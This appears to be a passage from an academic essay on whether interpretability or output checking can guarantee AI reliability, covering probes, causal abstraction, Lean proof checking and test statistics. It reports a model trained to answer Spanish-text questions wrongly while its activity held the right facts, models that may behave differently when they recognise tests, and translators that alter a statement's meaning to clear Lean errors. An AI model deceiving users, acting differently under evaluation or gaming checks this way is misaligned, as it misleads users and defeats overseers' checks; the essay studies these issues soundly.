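The last claim connects the pattern with reliability. If the pattern is right in a fraction a of cases and the answer agrees with the pattern in a fraction b, the answer is right in at least a + b − 1 of cases. With a = 0.99 and b = 0.98, that is at least 97%. This would be a guarantee if the assessors had reason to think that both figures also hold for untested cases.

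### Dogs and other furry animals

Suppose researchers train a probe to detect dogs from a model's activity and test it on 1,000 labelled sentences. Of these, 500 are about furry dogs, 480 are about lizards, fish and other animals without fur, and 20 are about cats. The probe scores 98%. It could be detecting dogs and making 20 errors, or it could be detecting fur and misclassifying only the 20 sentences about cats.

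| What the probe picks up | Errors on dogs | Errors on lizards and fish | Errors on cats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, with errors at random | about 10 | about 10 | 0 or 1 | 98% |
| fur, without any errors | 0 | 0 | 20 | 98% |

The sentences about cats make up only a fiftieth of the test, but they show that the pattern doesn't stand for fur, because cats have fur and aren't dogs. Sentences about hairless dogs could also show this, but another thousand about spaniels and lizards couldn't, because spaniels are furry dogs and lizards are neither furry nor dogs. This result excludes only fur. The pattern might still stand for animals that people take for walks, and the assessors would need different test cases to check that.

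Researchers can rule out rival interpretations of a representation more thoroughly when the text describes an artificial world, because they know every variable that went into it. Nobody has such a list for ordinary English. For this reason, Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, used a synthetic grid-navigation task. They found strong evidence that a language model had learned to represent variables that the text never states.

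Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives an exact sense to "carries information". Let Z be the property (dog or not) and h the model's activity. The information that h carries about Z is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z, and a probe puts a lower limit on it:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L,

where L is the probe's average loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the right label. If half the sentences are about dogs, H(Z) is one bit. A probe that is right 98% of the time, and always 98% confident, has a loss of about 0.14 bits. The activity then carries at least 0.86 bits of information about dogs. The sum comes out the same whether the probe has picked up dogs or fur.

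Some philosophical theories treat representation as mainly a matter of carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on such theories nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But carrying information is easy to do. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that, under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same activity in BERT, this activity holds exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Processing the sentence can't add information about the property, and under that assumption it doesn't lose any. "A spaniel is asleep" already carries the information that a dog is asleep, for anyone with a dictionary, so finding that information inside the model is not very surprising.

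A flexible enough probe can also act as the dictionary by learning the labels itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, called a *control task*. Researchers give each word a random label, perhaps one label for "spaniel" and "trout" and another for "poodle" and "newt", then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in the model's training text groups the words this way, so a probe that succeeds must be memorising which word gets which label. A score of 98% for dogs means little if the probe also gets 95% on the random labels, but much more if it gets 55%. Control tasks can't show whether a probe is detecting dogs or fur, however, because fur is a real regularity that a model could easily have learned.

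Accuracy can also be misleading when most of the correct answers are "no". *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses probes to predict which objects are in each of seven boxes, which hold up to three objects each. If all the boxes are full, a probe that always predicts "not in this box" is correct for 18 of the 21 objects for each box, or 86%. The paper warns that its measure can overestimate for this reason.

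### Changing the pattern

Researchers test whether a model uses the information by altering its internal activity and checking how the output changes. In the most common version, they run the model on two sentences. The *base* might be "A lizard is asleep" and the *source* "A spaniel is asleep". They copy the suspected dog pattern from the source run into the base run, leave the rest unchanged, and let the model finish. If its output now implies that there is a dog, that output depends on what they copied.

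Altering a model's internal activity to test what that activity represents may change more than intended. Harding discusses the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", for which BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If BERT relies on a pattern of activity that carries whether the subject is singular or plural, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same activity may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, and damaging that too could produce the same result. So the alteration has to remove only the information being tested.

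It's also unclear what counts as removing it, because nobody knows how the later stages of the computation read the pattern. Harding's solution is to use probes as stand-ins for those stages. An alteration a removes the information about Z from the activity h if it leaves every plausible and successful probe g less certain than before:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

A probe might count as plausible if it is linear (it only takes weighted sums of the activity) and no larger than necessary. Harding treats these limits as provisional and a full account of them as an open problem. The result of an intervention therefore depends on a guess about how the model stores information, and that guess causes serious problems later.

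Interventions also need a sentence about cats, which have fur but aren't dogs. When researchers copy a pattern from the spaniel sentence into the lizard sentence, the answer changes whether the pattern stands for dogs or for fur, because spaniels are dogs with fur. If they copy it from "A cat is asleep" instead, the answer should stay "no" if the pattern stands for dogs and switch to "yes" if it stands for fur.

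### When a representation is wrong

Harding has three criteria for representation. A pattern must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to *misrepresent* the property. Harding includes the third because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by changing the pattern for "waltzes" from verb to noun, which should correct the classification if the explanation is right.

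The example is easy because everyone agrees what the pattern is for. Suppose the assessors find that the dog pattern is also active on every sentence about cats. They could describe it as a representation of dogs that is wrong about cats, or as a representation of fur that is right about them. Both descriptions fit all the evidence from activity and interventions. Harding settles such cases by looking at the system's task. If its job is to recognise dogs, a pattern that leads it to treat a cat as a dog is wrong.

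*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account of representation shouldn't depend on someone's choice of task, and that the possibility of error needn't be a criterion, because representing or misrepresenting something doesn't by itself explain a success or failure. Both objections seem reasonable for a theory of representation but don't matter much to an assessor, who knows what job the model is supposed to do. Whichever description is better, the assessor has found that the model will be wrong about cats.

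### Representations of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more because they are interested in beliefs. A model might internally mark statements as true or false and use the marks to determine what it writes. If assessors could read these marks, they could check the model's honesty on questions where they don't know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

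*Accuracy* means that the marks are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. People can test this only with well-settled facts, but those facts are also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting one of these other properties instead, just as the dog probe may be detecting fur.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't fix the problem.

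*Coherence* requires that the marks fit together logically and survive rephrasing. If a model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Assessors can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model shouldn't mark both as true. Coherence doesn't show that the marks track truth, though, because they could also be coherent if they tracked something else, such as what is true in a particular work of fiction.

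*Uniformity* requires a model to represent truth the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activity that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

The last condition, *use*, is close to Harding's. Marks and Tegmark tested it by shifting a model's activity along the supposed truth direction and checking whether the model got worse at judging whether statements were true. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Researchers who change a pattern from plural to singular know which verb form should follow, but if they change what a model takes to be true, the output they should expect depends on how the model uses its beliefs. A model that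 is trying to deceive someone needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does.

Herrmann and Levinstein think a model may have nothing that meets these conditions, in which case they wouldn't find it useful to credit it with beliefs. People who assess inference tasks only need to know which facts the model has taken from the premises it was given, whether or not it believes them.

### Who lives in Laos?

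Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a method that reads whole statements, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), from a model's activity. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", a probe for countries can find Laos and Peru in the activity, but not who lives where. They tested the method on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, using short texts about two people, each with a name, a country, a job and a favourite food.

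It has two parts. The first is a set of ordinary probes, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods. For each value, such as "Laos", the researchers averaged the activity associated with it and subtracted the average for all countries. The probe classifies new activity as "Laos" if it matches that pattern better than any other country's, and as no country if it matches none of the patterns well.

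The second part finds out which values belong together. Earlier work had suggested that the activity at a word is roughly a sum,

activity at "Alice" = pattern for Alice + binding pattern for person 1,

and that the activity at "Laos" includes a matching binding pattern. To locate these, Feng and colleagues first moved the binding patterns of the two people to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess whether Alice lives in Laos or Peru. They then calculated which small, simultaneous changes to "Alice" and "Laos" would bring back the right answer. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions turned out to be enough. The complete method finds every name, country, job and food in a text, and attaches each country, job and food to the name whose binding pattern it matches best.

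There is also evidence that the model uses these fifty dimensions. In texts about three people, the researchers swapped two people's activity in those dimensions and asked the model where each of them lived. The model gave the swapped answers. It did so even when the swap involved the third person, although the researchers had found the dimensions using texts about only two people. A rival method, trained on successful swaps between two people, failed to swap the second person with the third.

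The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. As a baseline, they also asked the model directly. Each text has six facts to recover. The overlap score is the number of statements in both the true set and the recovered set, divided by the number in either set.

| Text | All six right, asking | All six right, probes | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes |
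|---|---|---|---|---|
| templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| short stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| templates, "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| short stories, same instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, same instruction | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

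A method that found all six values but attached half of them to the wrong person would have an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33. The researchers got the same overlap when they replaced the fifty dimensions with random ones, so the probes clearly did more than detect which words were present.

In the lower half of the table, the model gives wrong answers while its activity still contains mostly the right facts. The instruction to answer the opposite is a slightly odd example, since a wrong answer is arguably what the instruction asks for. The last row is more worrying, because the researchers had trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, as someone might do to tamper with it without English speakers noticing. The probes recovered all six facts in only 9% of these texts, but they recovered most of the individual facts.

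Sometimes the internal record itself was wrong. When a text gave people genders that went against the stereotype for their jobs, both the model's answers and the probes became less accurate, though the probes' accuracy fell less. Feng and colleagues conclude that gender bias enters both when the model works out who has which property and when it answers.

The method is still far from being able to read an arbitrary document. Each category has between 14 and 60 possible values, and the binding patterns don't clearly separate the second and third person in a text about three. The facts in each text also never change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that when objects move between boxes, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't consistently encode the whole current arrangement in its activity at the last word. There may therefore be no single place to read the arrangement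 from.

### Any algorithm in any network

Feng and colleagues tested one piece of a mechanism. *Causal abstraction* is a more ambitious framework for matching a network's parts to the variables of a simpler model. A typical task is to complete texts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". One simple algorithm for this task has a single variable V, which records whether the person named first is also the giver. If so, the algorithm outputs the second name. Otherwise, it outputs the first.

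To test whether a network works this way, researchers look for an invertible mapping φ that rearranges the network's activity h into two blocks, one for V and one for everything else. They then take a base text b and a source text s, and build new activity from the V block of the source and the other block of the base:

h′ = φ⁻¹(V block of φ(h(s)), other block of φ(h(b))).

The network matches the algorithm if, for every base text b and source text s, its output from h′ is the output the algorithm gives for b when V is set to its value for s. If the base is the text about Juana and Kristi, and the first person gives in the source, the answer should change to "Kristi". In practice, researchers find φ by *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a mapping step by step so that as many swaps as possible give the algorithm's output. They then report the share of swaps that give this output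 on new pairs.

Nothing in this definition limits how complicated φ may be, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the omission is fatal. If five assumptions hold, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The assumptions are that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- no two inputs produce the same activity at any stage of the network
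- at every stage, some activity leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task.

All of these are at least roughly true of language models on tasks they can do. The result holds because no two inputs produce the same activity, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the exact input and work out what value V would have for it. After a swap, the mapping can pick activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires, because such activity always exists. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network does little more than store the input and produce an answer.

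A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task about who gave what to whom. With a flexible mapping, they matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models, whose parameters were still random. They also matched it, though less well, to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible mapping made it look as if it were running the algorithm from the start of training.

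In a second experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, with the items equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear mappings worked well in its early layers and much worse in the third, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of where the network computes each comparison. Flexible mappings worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so the apparent location depended on the choice of mapping. They worked for every algorithm except one that passes the first item along unchanged and does everything else at the end, for which no mapping got more than about half of the swaps right. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping was too small.

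### Which mappings to allow

The obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't apply to linear mappings, which can rotate the activity but not bend it. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, improving at about the same rate as the model learned the task. So a linear match seems to reveal something about the network, and it takes little work to check this by running the same search on an untrained copy.

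The restriction is justified only if models store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends it on the grounds that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a variable that a large pretrained language model both stores non-linearly and uses, although such cases were known in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Sutter and colleagues, however, see strong evidence in the literature that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If they are right, linear methods will miss those concepts, and methods flexible enough to find them will also find concepts that aren't there.

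Another reply is that the mapping in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and that a genuine explanation should also work on new inputs. This is somewhat persuasive, but the mappings for the Pythia models did pass tests on new texts, though only texts of the same kind. A stronger test would be to fit a mapping on sentences about gifts and mangoes and try it on a different sort of sentence, as Feng and colleagues did when they moved from templates to stories.

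Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also mislead. They imagine giving a language model a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no connection to anything later in the model, so it can't affect the output. A linear mapping can still make it seem that the subject's gender decides between "is" and "are".

For example, suppose this idle neuron has the value −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. Elsewhere the model has a value for grammatical number, −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and writes "are" whenever that value is above zero. A researcher treats the sum of the two values as the variable to swap and leaves their difference unchanged.

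| | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base: "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| source: "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| after the swap | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The number value has risen from −1 to 2, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". Both sentences were singular, and their activations differed only in a neuron that does nothing, but the mapping carried that difference over to a part of the model that affects the output.

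In this example, the model's ordinary behaviour shows that the explanation is false, because the unaltered model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A false explanation would be harder to notice in the dog example. Suppose a pattern for dogs drives the answers, and a second pattern records fur but has no effect on them. If the dogs in the test sentences are the only furry animals, a mapping that reads the fur pattern and changes the dog pattern will make every swap come out as though fur decided the answer. The unaltered answers will fit that explanation too. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such spurious variables in real models, in one task about grammatical agreement and another about adding two-digit numbers. The mappings were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations.

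Even a genuine match between a network and an algorithm may not be the only one. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that many algorithms can match the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention, yet this agreement may not determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. The locations are determined only if each of the algorithm's variables is required to have its own group of the network's variables, with no overlap between groups.

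This rule is the strictest of all when applied to single neurons. Several researchers doubt that networks store information so neatly, because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In the 2025 experiments, the rule generally gave the worst matches. Sutter and colleagues mention that Andrej Karpathy found a single neuron carrying meaningful information in a language model in 2015, but one such neuron doesn't show that most are like it.

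If most neurons turned out to have one main job each, researchers would no longer need to search for a mapping, which would leave much less freedom to find spurious matches. They would still have to work out what each neuron's job is. For example, a neuron that responds to every dog in a collection of texts may have the single job of responding to fur.

### Knowing what a model tracks

Moore's account of understanding requires representations similar to a person's. His conclusion has a different and weaker requirement, that we be assured of what a model's representations stand for. Assessors who know that a model's idea of a dog tracks fur know that it is unlike their own, but they also know that the model will be right about spaniels and wrong about cats, and can decide when to use it. Conversely, a model might have a perfectly human concept of a dog without anyone having checked. It would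 then be reliable about dogs, but nobody would have a guarantee that it was.

The weaker demand is also the only one that makes sense for patterns with no human counterpart, such as the invisible features that let a network label photos correctly. But to know what such a pattern tracks, assessors need a description that lets them tell which new cases have it. "Whatever this neuron responds to" is accurate but doesn't help them do this.

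Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, turn something like the weaker demand into a procedure. The auditor states in advance what each symbol should mean and how much error is acceptable, then measures how far the system's interpretation departs from that standard. The system doesn't have to resemble a person. Separate measurements cover single symbols, combinations of symbols, the effect of small disturbances, and whether a particular mechanism contributes to success. The audit also records which parts belong to the system and which the auditor supplied. A probe added for the test is part of the measuring instrument, so its success isn't evidence that the system itself interprets the pattern that way.

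Quigley and Maynard's demonstration is an agent that follows commands in a small grid. It interpreted each symbol accurately but failed on a combination that they had withheld from its training. Combining its own interpretations of the parts by the declared rule would have given the right result, so its interpretations of the individual symbols weren't at fault. Quigley and Maynard could show that a particular mechanism contributed to the agent's performance, but not that training had kept the mechanism for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that history before they count a state as representing anything. An assessor doesn't need it, because the model's next answer depends on what the mechanism does now.

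The results from Feng and colleagues cause a problem for both demands. Moore holds that sufficiently similar representations always come with reliability, but the model trained to mislead Spanish speakers still had most of the right facts in its activity and answered every question wrongly. Moore could reply that people also lie about things they understand, and that this is a failure of honesty. That seems a fair defence of his account of understanding, but the person who asked what Greg does for a living still gets a wrong answer. In terms of the bound a + b − 1, the pattern was often right, but the answers hardly ever agreed with it.

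### How far anyone has got

Evidence that a model carries information about something is easy to get, for models up to at least the size of Llama-3.1-70B. Evidence that a model uses the information is less common but not rare. It exists for who has what in Tulu-2-13b, for the truth of simple statements in the models that Marks and Tegmark studied, and, with linear mappings, for one grammatical task in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Some of this evidence may need another look in light of *Parasite Features*, particularly where it consists only of successful swaps.

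Tulu-2-13b's bias about people's jobs is also a fairly convincing case of internal error. The model's binding patterns kept their role when the text changed from templates to stories and from English to Spanish, the best result here for new kinds of input, although the share of texts with all six facts right fell from 97% to 26%. Some of that loss comes from the food probe rather than the binding patterns, since the probe found the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts. The early truth probes, by contrast, failed when the word "not" was added.

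None of these experiments shows that a representation is the only thing driving a language model's answers, and the lower half of the table for Tulu-2-13b shows that other things affect them too. To show that the dog pattern alone drives an answer, assessors would have to hold the pattern fixed, vary the rest of the model's activity, and find that the answer never changed. They would then have to repeat this on the kinds of sentence that users will write, most of which they can't list in advance.

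## How far can checking outputs replace knowledge of the representations?

Moore concludes that we must know what a model's representations stand for before we can guarantee its reliability. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a language model. The hardest case for Moore's conclusion is mathematics, where mathematicians already rely on conclusions from models whose internal patterns nobody has interpreted, because a separate program checks the proofs.

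### How a proof checker works

In a formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, someone, in practice a computer, has checked every step against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The program most mathematicians use for this is Lean. In Lean, a statement is a *type*, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Suppose h is a proof that 6 is even, and f is a proof that if 6 is even, then 36 is even. Then f applied to h, written "f h", is a proof that 36 is even. Lean's core program, the *kernel*, checks this by confirming that the statement f requires is exactly the one h proves. If h proved that 8 is even, the types wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the expression. A long proof nests many such steps, and the kernel checks all of them.

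Lean's kernel gets only the finished expression, so it makes no difference whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, argues in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel has to reject bad expressions without help, because someone with a false proof could bypass every other part of the system.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each of many unknowns takes one of k colours. Each rule links two unknowns, and for any colour of one it allows exactly one colour of the other. In some puzzles almost all the rules can hold at once, and in others almost none can. The conjecture is that, for large enough k, telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to do it would give a fast way to solve every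 problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean certificate and that hardly anyone understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI and called its central construction "alien craziness". People could establish that the proof was correct without knowing what any pattern in OpenAI's model stood for, or even following the argument.

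A checked proof avoids both gaps in inference tests. Tests with numbers up to 1,000 don't show what happens at 1,001, but a proof can cover all numbers. Permuting the referents also doesn't affect whether the proof passes, because the proof checker examines only the form of each step.

Moore could correctly answer that none of this makes the *model* reliable. A model that is wrong in 99 attempts out of 100 could still, with a checker, produce a correct proof after about 100 tries. The checker guarantees that any proof it accepts is correct, but not that the model will find one. A user who wants to know whether a theorem is true rarely needs more than that guarantee.

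A model's good test scores couldn't establish that a long proof it wrote is correct. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A model that got one line in a thousand wrong would make about 17,400 errors in a text of that length, and any of them might invalidate the proof.

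### Bugs in the checker

A checker is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the conjecture that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because its kernel skipped a check on certain complicated definitions. A second kernel, nanoda, which a different programmer had written from scratch, also accepted it, but only in a week-old version that had an unrelated bug.

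Lean's developers released a fix an hour after they received the report. De Moura concludes that a second checker is still worth having, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. That seems right, but the case also shows why we can't just multiply the checkers' error rates. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, at random, both would accept only one in a trillion. That calculation doesn't apply to a model that searches for anything the checkers will accept, because the bad proofs it produces aren't random.

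Even so, a checker is much easier to trust than a model. People wrote the kernel and can say what each part is for, so they could find the missing check and add it. The kernel therefore comes close to meeting Moore's demand, so the model doesn't need to meet it.

### What the formal statement means

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean, gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

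for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would pass. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a proof will pass and readers will think it establishes more than it does. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of each kind of mistake, based on the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K (such as the numbers from 0 to 1) reaches a maximum.

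| Formal version | Result |
|---|---|
| If K isn't empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. | faithful, and has a proof |
| The same, without the condition that K isn't empty. | false when K is empty, so no proof can pass |
| For every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x). | trivially true, since x can be y itself |

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a subtraction, and in Lean subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. The proof passed all six kernel checks. An ordinary calculation on 999,998 even numbers showed that 3 and 3 were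 wrong for all of them except 6.

A reader who takes the minus sign to stand for ordinary subtraction is mistaken about what it refers to, and will draw a false conclusion from a valid proof. Moore was right that someone has to know what the symbols stand for, but the symbols that matter are those in the formal statement. Anyone can look up their definitions in a library, whereas patterns inside a model have no such definitions.

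Reading them can still be a lot of work. Xena reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, the number is about 5,600, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that it has a proof. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't accidentally false. It is weaker evidence that the statement isn't slightly too easy to prove, though a trivial statement would presumably have had a much shorter proof.

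Failed proofs can also reveal a bad definition. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), AI agents translating a textbook omitted a condition from the end of a long definition. The agents later failed repeatedly to prove a theorem that depended on it, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert had to find the missing condition. In other cases, agents that inherited a wrong statement worked around it, and the error spread to everything they built on it.

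### How often formal statements are wrong

For *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation that *compiles* is well formed, but it may not mean the same as the original. The researchers therefore had two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade whether the meaning had survived, and accepted only translations that got at least nine out of ten from both. (For the last two rows, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.)

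| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages from Lean | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 198 | 131 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 |

Three people reviewed the 67 rejected translations in the third row, and a majority of them confirmed that 54 were wrong. An expert who checked a sample of the accepted translations found 3 of 70 wrong. If that rate holds for the rest, about 30% of the translations that compiled didn't mean what the textbook meant. One of the wrong translations was about a set of matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library defines its inverse as the zero matrix, so the set containing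 only the zero matrix satisfied the formal version but not the original.

The second row shows how a check can be misleading. When GPT-5.2 received Lean's error messages, it produced 149 more translations that compiled, but only 82 more that the judges accepted. A model can get rid of an error message by changing the meaning of the statement.

The newer models did much better. In a separate review, Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol checked the translations that the judge had rejected and classified only 1 of Astra's 25 and 3 of Opus's 29 as real errors. Opus was therefore partly judging its own work. The review also missed about one error in six compared with human labels, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, so the number of errors could be higher. The newer models may also have trained on these textbooks, which are public.

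An automatic judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 of those and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 of those and 99 good ones, so only 8% are real errors. People who find that eleven out of twelve rejections are mistaken may stop checking them.

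Research mathematics is harder to formalise than textbook statements. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume it did.

Checking a theorem in Lean doesn't establish that the written proof is correct either. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, but the Lean code uses five, which gives a weaker result. The theorem is correct either way, but a mathematician who uses the stronger bound from the written proof is relying on something Lean never checked. In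 a simpler experiment, Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that relied on a wrong factorisation into Lean, and it returned a correct proof that used the right factorisation.

Such silent repairs are a serious problem when the goal is to find mistakes. The system in *LeanSide* (2026) checks students' proofs one step at a time by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so it was about eleven times as likely to misrepresent an incorrect step as a correct one. In twelve cases the translator had corrected a small slip, such as a missing transpose, because the step wouldn't compile otherwise.

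### What testing can establish

Most inferences that people want from a model have no checker. No program can decide whether a witness statement supports a charge, so the assessors have to test the model on examples. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Assessors who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

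(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the failure rate p is below about 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million would take about three million tests with no failures. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

The tests have to be independent. If the 3,000 questions are really 300 questions in ten different wordings, the limit may be closer to 1 in 100. They also have to come from the same source as the later cases. Suppose a share d of later questions comes from somewhere else, and nothing is known about the model's performance there. The overall error rate could then be as high as

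(1 − d)/1,000 + d.

With d = 5%, this is about 5.1%, 51 times the original limit. Another 30,000 questions from the old source would lower only the first term and leave the total above 5%. Distribution shift therefore matters more than sample size once the sample is reasonably large.

Models can also recognise tests and may respond differently to them, because exam questions often look different from what people type at work. If so, the results on the 3,000 questions bound the error rate only for questions that look like exam questions. This is a greater worry for tests of whether a model follows safety rules than for tests of entailment, but a model might also, for example, work through an entailment question at greater length when it looks like part of an exam. Assessors can reduce the problem by drawing their sample from real use and marking the answers afterwards.

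Following the model's written reasoning would also help assessors. But in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing down the steps. Assessors would now have to examine the model's internal activity to find some of what they could once have read in its written reasoning.

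### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Some philosophers think a good record is enough to justify trusting a process. According to *process reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works, just as people had good reason to trust their eyesight before anyone understood the retina.

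Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called it *computational reliabilism*. They argue that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results even when it involves too many steps for a person to follow. Evidence that the simulation is reliable can come from checks that the program solves the right equations and fits known data, tests of whether its results hold under small changes in the assumptions, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

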